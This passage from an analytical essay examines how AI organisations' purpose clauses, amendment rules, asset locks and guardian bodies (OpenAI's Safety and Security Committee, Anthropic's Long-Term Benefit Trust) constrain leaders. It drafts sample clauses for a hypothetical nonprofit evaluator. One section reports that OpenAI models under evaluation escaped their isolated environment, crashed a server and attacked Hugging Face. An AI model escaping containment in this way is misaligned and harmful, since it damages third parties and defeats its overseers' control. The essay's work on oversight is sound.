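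OpenAI replaced its capped-profit company with a PBC in October 2025. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) kept the mission in the nonprofit's certificate and required the PBC to have an identical mission. The PBC must also publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) welcomes this as a renewed commitment, but points out that the Charter's promise to stop competing is not in the PBC's certificate, where it would have to be to bind the company.

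The memorandum also required a priority rule in the PBC's certificate. On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. On other matters, they balance interests as the directors of any PBC do. Not For Private Gain criticises the rule for not explicitly covering other decisions in which commercial interests could conflict with the mission, such as lobbying. A company could follow the rule when it releases a model and still lobby against a law that would make releases safer.

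### The missing word in the tax return

American charities describe their mission each year on their tax return, Form 990. OpenAI changed its description six times in nine filings, according to Fortune (2026). Ebrahim noticed that the return covering 2024 omitted the word "safely" and the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). He read the change as a sign that profit now ranked above safety, and argued that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety when neither mission explicitly mentions it.

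The new description repeats the main sentence of the 2020 certificate, so the deletion brought the tax return into line with the binding text and changed nobody's legal duties. It may still reflect management's priorities. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, thinks the description carries legal weight because the IRS can use it to judge whether a charity is keeping to its mission. Queen of Angels's statements to tax officials helped establish that it had to keep running its hospital, and OpenAI's older returns might have a similar effect. So might its application for tax exemption, in which it said it did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment", according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

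Whether a court will consider such evidence depends on the state. Not For Private Gain explains that courts in California and Delaware read articles much as they read contracts. California courts will consider outside evidence for any meaning the words can reasonably have, while Delaware courts will do so only if the words are ambiguous. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, so a court might never consider its old tax returns.

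Ebrahim's concern about accountability still applies, because the certificate merely permits work on safety. Delaware's attorney general appears to read the clause more strongly. Delaware News (2025), her office's announcement, describes a mission of benefiting humanity "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". A future attorney general could read the clause more weakly, with some support from the text. OpenAI could have avoided this doubt by writing "shall" instead of "may".

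### What Anthropic's purpose leaves open

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, gives the company's public benefit as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". Willison (2026) quotes a 2021 certificate whose stated aim was the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The later wording covers preventing a catastrophe more naturally, since that would benefit humanity but would hardly be a cultural improvement.

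This purpose is to carry out an activity, whereas OpenAI's is to achieve an outcome. OpenAI could stop building AI, help somebody else to do it well, and still serve its purpose. Anthropic's directors would find that harder to justify under a purpose of developing advanced AI. They could argue that responsible development sometimes means not developing, and a court might well agree, but their argument would depend on the word "responsibly". Anthropic is a company, so the law that required Queen of Angels to keep running its hospital does not apply directly.

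"Responsibly" sets no standard that an outsider could check. One director could cite it to justify delaying a model for more tests, and another to justify releasing the model before a less careful rival releases one. "Advanced AI" and "long-term benefit" are just as vague. The stated benefit also does not take priority over profit, because Anthropic's directors, like those of any PBC, only have to balance the two.

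The openness is partly deliberate. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the PBC form gives the board legal latitude to weigh different considerations. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* reports that the founders believe the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technical development and commercialisation. Anyone who accepts that belief will want a clause that lets the board compete. But such a clause makes it very hard to show that a particular decision to compete went too far, so Anthropic's protection depends more on who sits on the board than on the wording of the purpose.

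### A clause for the example evaluator

The example evaluator has no shareholders, so its clause can be stricter. The left-hand column below is a complete draft, apart from the rules on amendment and on assets after closure.

| Text of the clause | What the words do |
|---|---|
| The corporation is a nonprofit organised exclusively for charitable, scientific and educational purposes under section 501(c)(3), and not for the private gain of any person. | Meets the basic requirement for tax exemption. It is not enough alone, because countless activities are scientific or educational. |
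| Its specific purpose is to reduce the risk that advanced AI systems cause serious harm | States the end as an outcome. Testing can stop if something else comes to work better. |
| to the public in any country. | Names the beneficiaries. Developers and funders may benefit along the way, but the work is not for them. |
| It shall pursue this purpose only by one or more of these means: testing AI systems and their safeguards, researching how to make either more reliable, and informing the public and governments of its findings. | "Only" closes the list, and "one or more" lets the board drop a method. The methods themselves are broad. |
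| It shall publish its methods and findings unless publication would increase the risk of serious harm. | Stops a customer from buying silence, with an exception for dangerous information. |
| It shall not train a frontier model for any reason, or do work whose main effect is to make frontier models more capable. | Bans the activity whatever the motive. "Main effect" spares tests that happen to teach developers something. |
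| No substantial part of its activities shall be attempts to influence legislation, except as section 501(h) allows, and it shall not support or oppose any candidate for public office. | Repeats limits that tax law imposes anyway, so that directors see them. |
| When this purpose conflicts with income, growth or the corporation's survival, the directors shall follow the purpose. | Sets the priority. "Survival" matters because a threat to jobs is the hardest pressure to resist. |
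| "Serious harm" means death or grave injury on a large scale, comparable damage to services on which people depend, or people's loss of the ability to correct or shut down an AI system. | Replaces "safety", which some people use for offensive language and others for the loss of human control. |
| "Advanced AI system" means one at least as capable as the best publicly available two years earlier, or any other that the directors find could cause serious harm. | Moves with the field. A fixed threshold of computing power would go out of date. |
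| "Frontier model" means one that its developer expects, when training starts, to match or exceed the best model then publicly available. | Leaves the evaluator free to train small models and to adapt existing ones for tests. |
| If any director doubts whether an activity falls within this article, the directors with no interest in that activity shall decide before it starts, and shall record their reasons. | Lets a single director force a decision. The attorney general can still ask a court to disagree. |

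The definition of serious harm will disappoint some people because it excludes harms such as unfair hiring software unless the damage reaches a very large scale. They may be right that such harms deserve attention, but an evaluator with 30 staff cannot cover everything, and if the founders leave the choice open, a later funder may make it for them. Ministers narrowed the British institute's remit in a similar direction through an announcement, whereas here the founders make the choice at the start, in the binding text.

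Two phrases depend heavily on the directors' honesty, because the directors must decide whether an older system could cause serious harm and what the main effect of a piece of work is. Removing this judgement would make the clause so rigid that it stops good work. The duty to record reasons at least lets a later reader check the directors' reasoning.

### Testing the clause on three proposals

Suppose a developer offers $1.5 million for software that checks its models for help with biological weapons, and wants to be the only user. The software passes the first question because it tests for serious harm. The exclusive licence is a problem because the evaluator must publish its methods unless publication would increase the danger, and a customer's wish for an advantage over its rivals does not meet that exception. The board could sell the software without exclusivity, and perhaps keep the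 most dangerous test questions secret. Under the priority rule, the directors must not count the $1.5 million in favour of exclusivity. If the software instead measured how much customers enjoyed the chatbot, the proposal would fail the first question because it would not reduce any risk of serious harm.

The evaluator's chief scientist then proposes training a frontier model "to study it". She argues that nobody can understand the dangers of a system without being able to build one. This view is respectable. The OpenAI Charter, as Not For Private Gain quotes it, states that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough, and Anthropic's founders believed something similar. If the purpose clause stated only the organisation's goal, a board could approve the project on this reasoning in good faith. The project would also need far more than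 $9 million, and the investors who supplied the money would want a return.

The draft forbids the project whatever the reason for it, which could turn out to be a mistake. If developers stopped giving outsiders access to their models, an independent evaluator might learn very little without a model of its own. The board would then have to ask for a change to the clause and defend the change in public. That is much better than discovering after three years that work described as research has turned the evaluator into a developer.

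The last proposal is to move half the staff from research to lobbying for an AI safety law. Such a law might reduce serious harm more than any test, so the end does not rule the proposal out. The permitted means allow the evaluator to tell governments what it has found, but lobbying on this scale goes well beyond that, and tax law is also an obstacle.

An American charity may lobby, provided that lobbying is not a substantial part of what it does. Since "substantial" is vague, section 501(h) of the tax code lets most charities choose a spending limit instead. The limit is 20% of the first $500,000 of a charity's spending on its exempt purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million. If the evaluator's whole $9 million budget counts, the sum is:

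$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $375,000 = $600,000

That would pay for two members of staff, while half the staff would cost $4.5 million. The evaluator could spend only a quarter of the $600,000 on urging the public to press legislators. Nonpartisan research does not normally count as lobbying, nor does advice that a legislative committee has requested in writing, so the evaluator could still be useful to lawmakers. Supporters of the proposal could set up a separate organisation of a kind that may lobby freely, though donations to it would not be tax-deductible. In England and Wales, a charity may campaign for a change in the law that would advance its purpose, but it cannot have changing the law as its purpose, and it must never support a political party.

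### Can words bind determined leaders?

Many people doubt that drafting matters much, because leaders who want to change course can reinterpret the clause or amend it, and they usually know the organisation better than anyone who might object. OpenAI's history supports this doubt. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) presented its planned restructuring as the latest step in nearly a decade of "continuous evolution in furtherance of its mission". A purpose of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity can fit both a small nonprofit laboratory and a company with outside shareholders, and a board can sincerely believe that it has been faithful to that purpose throughout.

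But this argument is stronger against vague words than against words in general. If an employee objects that a project fails to benefit humanity, the chief executive can disagree. It is harder to dispute that a project breaks a ban on training frontier models. An employee who notices such a breach can take it to a director, who can demand a recorded decision under the last part of the draft clause. If the directors approve the project anyway, the attorney general can take the breach to court. Delaware's Supreme Court held in *Oberly v. Kirby*, which Not For Private Gain cites, that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a "special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". Neglect of those goals is easier to show when they are narrow.

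Queen of Angels is good evidence that an old purpose clause can block a board's considered plan, even a generous one, but weaker evidence that a clause can stop leaders who mean to evade it. The hospital and its religious order brought the case themselves, asking the court to confirm that the lease was valid, and the attorney general already knew what they proposed. A less scrupulous board would have kept quiet, and the clause would have had no effect until someone outside the board with the power to act found out.

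## Making the purpose hard to change and the assets hard to remove

Leaders can escape a purpose clause without breaking it if they can amend it. Amending it is easy under the default rules in Delaware and fairly hard under those in England, but founders can make it harder in either place.

### The default rules

A Delaware nonprofit can change its purpose with one vote of its board. The rule is in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, in the version in force since 1 August 2026. The governing body of a nonstock corporation (one without shares, the usual form for a nonprofit) proposes the change, a majority of that body's full membership votes for it, and the corporation files a certificate with the state. If the example evaluator has nine directors, five of them can rewrite its purpose. The statute does not require any official's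 consent. Money given under the old clause may stay tied to it, as OpenAI's critics argue, but someone would have to argue that in court.

In a Delaware PBC, the board must declare a change to the purpose advisable, and the holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must then approve it. Until 2020, dropping the public benefit required two thirds of the stock. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020) explains that the higher threshold had discouraged some companies from becoming PBCs, because investors might worry about how they would get out. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2020) reports the same reduction for companies becoming PBCs. The Delaware Code's PBC provisions now set no special vote, so the ordinary majority applies unless the certificate sets a higher one. Shares that are not voted still count towards the total, so if 80%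 of the stock is voted, more than 62.5% of those votes must be in favour. The old rule would have required about 83%.

An English charitable company needs a special resolution to change its purposes, passed by 75% of the members voting at a meeting. This is a weak barrier where the trustees are the only members, because the same people vote twice. The regulator, the Charity Commission, is a stronger barrier. Under the *Charities Act 2011*, a change to the charity's purposes or to the clause on assets after closure has no effect without the Commission's prior written consent. The Commission must consider the charity's original purposes, how close the new purposes are to those they replace, and whether the new ones suit current conditions. The Act has the same rule for the charitable incorporated organisation, a legal form reserved for charities. Even small changes of wording may need consent,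 according to the Commission's *Charitable companies*. Withers' *Charity Commission issues updated guidance on changing governing documents* (2026) reports that the Commission's guidance now has more detail on conflicts of interest and on consulting people about changes.

### Raising the bar

The simplest addition is a supermajority requirement. The Delaware Code's *Formation* allows a certificate to require more votes than the statute does. If the evaluator's certificate required three quarters of all directors, seven of the nine would have to agree, and any three could block a change. Delaware also lets a corporation alter such a rule only by the same larger vote. But the rule does little to stop a united board, and boards that choose their own successors are often united.

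Requiring two votes several months apart gives a board time to recover from a crisis, and gives staff and funders time to object. No board should rewrite its purpose during a crisis like OpenAI's in November 2023. But the statute automatically protects only requirements for a larger vote, not requirements for a delay. If a simple majority can amend the delay rule, five directors can delete it and change the purpose on the same day. Founders therefore have to list the amendment rule among the provisions it protects.

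A vote by somebody outside the board is harder to bypass. A Delaware nonprofit may create a class of member that votes only on one specified kind of decision. A university or another charity could then veto changes of purpose without helping to run the organisation. In a company, a special share can carry the same veto. The search engine Ecosia gave one to the Purpose Foundation in 2018 so that Ecosia's owners could not sell the company for their own profit.

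Delaware law requires the holders of a class of shares to approve any amendment to the certificate of incorporation that would weaken their class's rights. Other stockholders therefore cannot vote a veto share away by themselves, but they may be able to remove it through a merger. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), Delaware's Supreme Court let preferred stockholders vote on a merger that would have wiped out their rights, because the certificate covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Preferred stockholders whose certificate lacked those words had lost a similar case nine years earlier.

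English companies can entrench an article by requiring more than the usual 75% of votes to change it. They can also require the consent of an outsider or of one class of shareholder, as Myerson's *Entrenchment Provisions in Articles of Association* explains. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, the members can still remove an entrenched article if they all agree, and a court with power to alter the articles can change it too. A charity whose trustees are its only members is therefore better protected by admitting one independent member, who could refuse to agree, than by raising the percentage.

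Notice to a regulator is the mildest of these devices. A Delaware certificate could require the board to send any proposed change of purpose to the attorney general two months before voting. This would give the attorney general advance warning but no veto.

### Locking the assets

An organisation can lose everything it needs to pursue its purpose, even if the purpose never changes. An asset lock is meant to prevent this, but most locks protect less than founders assume.

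American charities need a dissolution clause to qualify for tax exemption. The usual wording sends any remaining assets to any exempt purpose, or to a government for public use. Federal tax law would therefore allow the example evaluator to close and give its money to an opera house. State law may be stricter, as California's is, but founders who want the money to stay in AI safety should write that into the clause.

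If a charitable company in England amends its constitution so that it stops being a charity, the *Charities Act 2011* requires its past gifts, and income that accrued before the change, to still be used for charity. The community interest company (CIC), which Parliament created in 2004 for businesses that serve a community without being charities, has an asset lock built into its legal form. A CIC may not transfer assets for less than full value, except to another asset-locked body or for the community's benefit. If it has shareholders, it can normally pay them no more than 35% of its distributable profits as dividends. It can become a charity but not an ordinary company. A CIC that tests AI models could therefore raise money from investors, though the dividend cap would probably put off anyone hoping for the returns that AI developers offer.

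These locks all protect the value of assets but not the use of particular ones. Suppose the example evaluator sells its test software to a developer for a fair price of $3 million. The $3 million remains charitable, so the lock has worked, but the evaluator can no longer do its job. An exclusive licence can have the same result even though the evaluator still legally owns the software. A fair price is also hard to establish when there is only one serious buyer and the directors hope to work for it.

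Mergers are easier to control. A Delaware nonprofit may not merge with a PBC, although the provision that forbids this does not stop it from selling its assets to one. No legal restriction can keep staff from leaving. If 20 of the evaluator's 30 employees joined a new company, they would take most of its skill with them, and California, where many AI organisations work, enforces almost no non-compete agreements. The evaluator could still stop them from taking its software and confidential data.

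### How Patagonia separated votes from money

A for-profit company has a further problem, because whoever buys the shares normally gets both the profits and the votes. Patagonia, the American outdoor clothing company, separated them in 2022. In *Earth is now our only shareholder*, Chouinard (2022) explained that he and his family decided against selling the company and giving away the proceeds because a new owner might have dropped its values. Instead, the Patagonia Purpose Trust received 2% of the shares and all the votes. The Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that campaigns on the environment, received the other 98%, which carry no votes but bring in the profits that Patagonia does not reinvest. The trust must approve any change to the company's governing document, including its stated purpose. The nonprofit gains most from higher profits, but it cannot vote to weaken the purpose to raise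 them.

In its first full impact report, covering the year to April 2025, Patagonia credits $180 million of Holdfast funding with supporting land and water conservation (Suston Magazine). But Fortune (2022) objected that the family had given away the profits and kept control. Chouinard's own account supports this objection, since he says the family will elect and oversee the trust's leaders. The structure protects the purpose from outside buyers, but it depends on the family staying loyal to that purpose.

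Traditional common law does not accept a private trust without an identifiable beneficiary, but a Delaware statute does, as Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* notes. Facebook used that statute to set up independent oversight, according to Business Law Today (2019). Groff and Gary point out that Oregon has its own version, called a stewardship trust. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that trusts suit long commitments because trustees must act in good faith for the trust's objectives. A commentary on JD Supra argues that a trust with no beneficiaries may not be a true trust, because nobody would have standing to enforce it. Drafters usually address this by naming an enforcer in the trust deed, which helps only if the enforcer is independent and has money for lawyers.

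A developer could copy this structure if it no longer needed to sell voting shares. Patagonia was a profitable family company, but a developer that must raise billions has to persuade investors to accept non-voting shares, and its founders may have given up control before they consider it.

### The Buck Trust and the Barnes Foundation

A strong lock on an organisation's purpose and assets lets its founders overrule people who know more about its present circumstances. Two American disputes show how courts have handled this.

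Beryl Buck died in 1975 and left oil shares, worth perhaps $10 million, to help the needy and fund other charitable work in Marin County, California. In 1979 Shell bought the oil company, and the bequest grew to about $260 million. Marin was one of the richest counties in the country, so in 1984 the San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the income, asked a court to apply cy-près and let it spend part of the money in poorer counties nearby. The court refused in 1986, because Marin still had charitable needs and spending the money there was still possible, even if less efficient. The foundation gave up its role, and a new Marin foundation took over.

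Albert Barnes opened his art collection near Philadelphia as a school in the 1920s. His trust deed required the paintings to stay where he had hung them. Half a century after his death, the foundation that held the collection was running out of money, and three other foundations offered to help raise $150 million if it moved to the city centre. In 2004 a Pennsylvania judge approved the move. He treated the location as a detail of how the trust was run, which a court may change to save the trust's main purpose. The new gallery, with the old rooms recreated inside it, opened in 2012.

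Supporters of the move say it saved the collection, while opponents say the trustees gave up too soon on cheaper ways to stay. The courts made the trust with more money than it could sensibly spend follow its founder's terms, but let the nearly broke one depart from them. Courts look for failure, so a purpose that is merely wasteful can last for decades. This also gives a board that wants to be free of a restriction some reason to let its finances get worse, or at least not to look hard for a remedy.

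English law is more flexible. The *Charities Act 2011* allows cy-près when a charity has fulfilled a gift's purpose as far as it can, when others adequately provide for the need, when the purpose has become useless or harmful, or when it is no longer "a suitable and effective method" of using the property. The San Francisco Foundation might have done better under that last test, though it would still have had to deal with the spirit of Buck's gift. Trustees have a duty to seek a change when the law permits one. An incorporated charity would normally amend its articles with the Commission's consent, because the Commission makes schemes for such charities only in exceptional circumstances, according to Radcliffe Chambers' *Problematic Purposes and Tricky Trustees Charities Webinar* (2023).

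### When a clause may be obsolete in five years

Beryl Buck's purpose was still workable ten years after her death, but an AI organisation's purpose may become outdated sooner. OpenAI had dropped its open-source promise by 2020, and there was a real concern that open release might help dangerous users. If the example evaluator needed two years in court to change an outdated clause, it would spend $18 million in that time, partly on work it no longer believed in.

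Founders can schedule reviews in which the board openly decides whether the purpose still works, so that it does not drift through neglect. These reviews also give anyone who dislikes the purpose a regular chance to attack it. Each review should therefore end in a published report, and any amendment should still go through the full procedure.

In general, it is better to entrench only the organisation's aims and prohibitions and let the board change the strategy freely. The organisation can then act on what it learns, while the parts that funders most want to loosen stay protected. This works badly if the aims or prohibitions turn out to be mistaken, as the evaluator's ban on training frontier models might. The board then has to use the slow route to change them, but a good reason for the change should be more likely than a tempting offer to last through a wait of several months.

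An emergency route covers cases where waiting would do harm. Delaware law allows this because a provision in the certificate can depend on an outside event, including another body's decision, if the certificate clearly states how the event affects the provision. A board might declare an emergency because it is short of money, so the clause should exclude financial trouble as a ground and make any exception expire.

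### Amendment and dissolution clauses for the example evaluator

The draft below combines these devices. The guardian member is another charity that receives no funding from developers, and its only power is to approve or refuse the changes listed.

| Text of the clause | What the words do |
|---|---|
| The protected provisions are the specific purpose, the prohibitions, the priority rule, the definitions, the dissolution article and this article. A majority of all directors may amend anything else, including the list of permitted means. | Separates the core from the methods. "This article" entrenches the amendment rule itself. |
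| The corporation may change a protected provision only if three quarters of all directors approve the same text at two meetings at least six months apart, and the guardian member then consents in writing. | Requires seven of nine directors, twice, and an outsider. |
| At least 60 days before the first meeting, the board shall publish the proposed text and its reasons, and send both to the attorney general and to every current funder. | Prevents a quiet change. |
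| These rules apply to any change made by amendment, merger, consolidation, conversion or otherwise. | Closes the route that the *Avatex* stockholders nearly lost to. |
| Assets that the corporation holds when a new purpose takes effect shall remain subject to the old one, unless a court orders otherwise. | Removes the reward for changing the purpose to get at the money. |
| Every three years the board shall publish a report on whether the purpose and the definitions still serve the public. | Forces a review without lowering the bar for amendment. |
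| If delay would create a risk of serious harm, three quarters of all directors and the guardian member may suspend a definition or the duty to publish for up to 180 days, once in any two years. They may not suspend a prohibition. Lack of money is not a ground. | Allows a quick response to a technical surprise, and keeps commercial emergencies out. |
| The corporation shall not sell, exclusively license or give away its main tests, data or name without the guardian member's consent and an independent valuation. | Protects the tools as well as their price. |
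| On dissolution, after paying its debts, the corporation shall transfer its assets to one or more section 501(c)(3) organisations that work to reduce serious harm from advanced AI and that no developer controls. The guardian member shall approve the choice. If there is none, a court shall choose the closest charitable purpose. | Narrows the tax-law clause, and falls back on cy-près if the field itself has gone. |

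Suppose the chief scientist persuades the board to lift the ban on training frontier models. With notice on 1 March, the first vote could take place at the end of April and the second at the end of October. The evaluator would spend about $6 million in those eight months, so the delay is costly if she is right. If the true reason for the change is an investor's offer, the investor may lose interest during the delay, and people who object will know whom to contact.

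Three stubborn directors, or a guardian member that has stopped paying attention, could also block an amendment that everybody else thinks necessary. A lower threshold would reduce that risk, but it would also make it easier for a funder to win the votes it needs. The higher threshold is probably better for an organisation that gets a quarter of its income from the companies it tests. A research institute with a secure endowment could reasonably choose two thirds and a shorter wait.

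## Bodies that guard the purpose from outside management

The guardian member in the draft clauses can refuse a change to the purpose, but a board can abandon the purpose without proposing a change, for example by continuing to sign chatbot contracts. Preventing that takes a fuller guardian body, which is separate from management and can appoint directors, remove them or block decisions to protect the purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic both have one, as does the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose board has had 25 years to test its powers.

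### What a guardian needs

A guardian's most useful power is to appoint and remove directors, because directors hire the chief executive and approve the budget. A guardian that can appoint directors but not remove them has to wait for a term to end before it can correct a mistake. A veto is a faster way to stop a single decision, such as a sale of the organisation, but only if the guardian hears about the decision in time.

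Management normally controls what outsiders hear, so a guardian needs the right to see board papers and to question staff in private. Reading an AI organisation's papers takes technical skill as well as time, and volunteers who meet four times a year will struggle to do it. The guardian therefore needs some staff, and funding that management can't cut off when the two disagree.

The guardian's members should have no shares, job or contract that depends on the organisation's commercial success. They should not also be the directors they supervise, since they would then be judging their own decisions. The guardian also needs protection from being overruled, because if the people it supervises can rewrite its rules, they can take away all its other powers.

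A well-protected guardian can also be wrong, or too friendly with management, and its protection then makes the problem hard to correct. This is a good reason to let somebody overrule it, but how well that works depends largely on who they are and what they would gain by doing so.

### OpenAI's restructuring

Until October 2025, investors in the company controlled by OpenAI's nonprofit could earn only up to a fixed multiple of their money. OpenAI wanted to remove this cap, and at first it also proposed to end the nonprofit's control. It dropped that plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. She hired her own lawyers and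 financial adviser, and her review took just over a year.

Under the final plan, the company became a PBC without a profit cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the PBC's shares. Not For Private Gain (2026) values that stake at close to $200 billion.

The Foundation controls the PBC through a separate class of shares, Class N. According to the California Attorney General's memorandum, while the Foundation holds these shares, it alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. The memorandum calls only the power to appoint "sole", so the PBC's certificate could allow stockholders to remove directors too. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or its material assets, or weaken the Class N shares. It also needs approval to create other shares that vote on directors, with some exceptions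 for acquisitions. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares.

The Safety and Security Committee, part of the Foundation's board, supervises safety day to day. It reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can demand extra precautions, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The PBC must also sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. Like the PBC's board, the committee must consider only the mission when making safety decisions.

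The committee's chair cannot sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Within a year of the restructuring, at least one more director had to serve on the Foundation's board but not the PBC's.

The attorney general kept a supervisory role for his office. The Foundation must give him 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a material cut in its own rights. It must do the same before either organisation moves its headquarters out of California. He can hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense, and an incomplete notice does not count. But he has no veto, so if he objects he has to persuade the Foundation or go to court. Three weeks is very little time, since Delaware needed a year for the last transaction.

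### The committee's first year

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over OpenAI's change of course, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. He said that nobody at the company had pushed back. Not For Private Gain finds this encouraging, though OpenAI has not published the dates or the reasons. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee asked only for delays the company didn't mind.

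A harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the models crashed an internal server. The company repaired it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later, and within a week the models attacked Hugging Face.

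Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard any of this before the attack. The memorandum is most explicit about the committee's power over releases, and these models had not been released. But the committee's remit also covers how models are developed, so it could probably have insisted on stopping the tests if it had known about them. Its access to information therefore looks like a weaker point than its authority. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee the investigation.

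The overlap between the two boards is just as worrying. When Not For Private Gain published its review in September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the PBC's board. OpenAI had added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards during the year. Each runs a company that OpenAI's website presents as a notable customer. If the PBC's board negotiated a sale, nearly the same people would decide, as the Foundation's board, whether to block it. The memorandum's main remedy for directors who serve on both boards is annual training on their duties.

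OpenAI also appointed Paul Christiano that September. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, and once led alignment research at OpenAI. He counts towards the required number of separate directors only if he sits on the Foundation's board and not the PBC's. His technical knowledge is at least as valuable as the extra seat, because a committee of part-time directors must judge evidence prepared by company researchers.

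The committee does not seem to have staff of its own. Not For Private Gain found that the Foundation had hired people to make grants, but found no public sign that it had hired anyone to help supervise the company. The Foundation also had no chief executive. This is odd, because the memorandum obliges the PBC to supply whatever staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision if the two disagree. The Foundation could therefore demand an oversight team now. It would do better to hire one with its own money, since staff lent by the company would depend on the company for promotion.

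Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring, and it can judge only from public information. The committee may have done useful work in private. OpenAI answered some of the criticism on 18 August, when it promised new safeguards and an update to its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. The version then in force dated from April 2025 and didn't mention the committee's power to stop a release.

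The PBC could disclose more in its annual public report on progress towards the mission. The first report was due around the end of October 2026 and had not appeared when Not For Private Gain published its review in September. The group asked OpenAI to state in the report when the committee had used its powers, what counts as a "safety and security" decision, and whether the Class N shares would keep their powers if the company listed on a stock exchange. The definition of "safety and security" matters most, because the committee's approval right covers only those decisions.

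### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic's guardian is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance describes the original plan, under which the trust would elect a growing number of directors. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that in 2026 the company asked its shareholders to approve voting control for the co-founders, a second centre of power alongside the trust, before it sold shares to the public.

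Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the sale, at $83 a share, had closed. The main terms divide the company's stock into five classes. They were the same in the October prospectus and in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed three days before the closing.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Electing and removing the Class T directors | None |
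| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | None |
| A | The public and other investors | One vote per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The Class F share outvotes all other stockholders on any general matter that needs a simple majority. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the co-founders decides how to vote the share, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* adds that each remaining founder has one vote. While all seven remain, any four can therefore decide how to vote it.

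Anthropic states in its prospectus that the Class T directors will make up a majority of the board. But according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects only three of the seven directors on its own. The other stockholders elect three, which in practice means the founders do. The trust nominates the seventh, but cannot appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on this committee. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on such a committee, but they exempt companies controlled by one holder, and Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust's power over the board.

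On this account, the trust can rely on three of the seven seats and needs the founders' cooperation for its majority. If the committee rejected every nominee, the board could split three against three. The trust had already lost its majority to a vacancy. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that one of the trust's four seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three trust directors and three others, and the certificate then in force gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie.

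The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, is the chair. In January the trust added Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court (Anthropic, 2026). The trustees hold no shares, so they are better placed than most company directors to accept a loss for the sake of safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, doubts that they are the right people for the job, because the trust looks to him like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". AI safety expertise may matter less for choosing directors than for judging models, as OpenAI's committee must, but the trustees still need to recognise when a director is failing on safety.

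Anthropic's trust can't dismiss the chief executive. A company spokesperson said so to TheWrap in 2023 (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*), and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no such power in the 2026 prospectus. The trust would have to elect directors who were willing to dismiss the chief executive.

### Who can overrule Anthropic's trust

loops and Mowshowitz reach different conclusions about whether shareholders can overrule Anthropic's trust, but both can be right because they read different documents. In the certificate in force in early October, loops found nothing that let other shareholders override the trust, and reported that converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent. loops expected Anthropic to amend that certificate before the share sale. Mowshowitz read the prospectus for the structure that replaced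 it, and writes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

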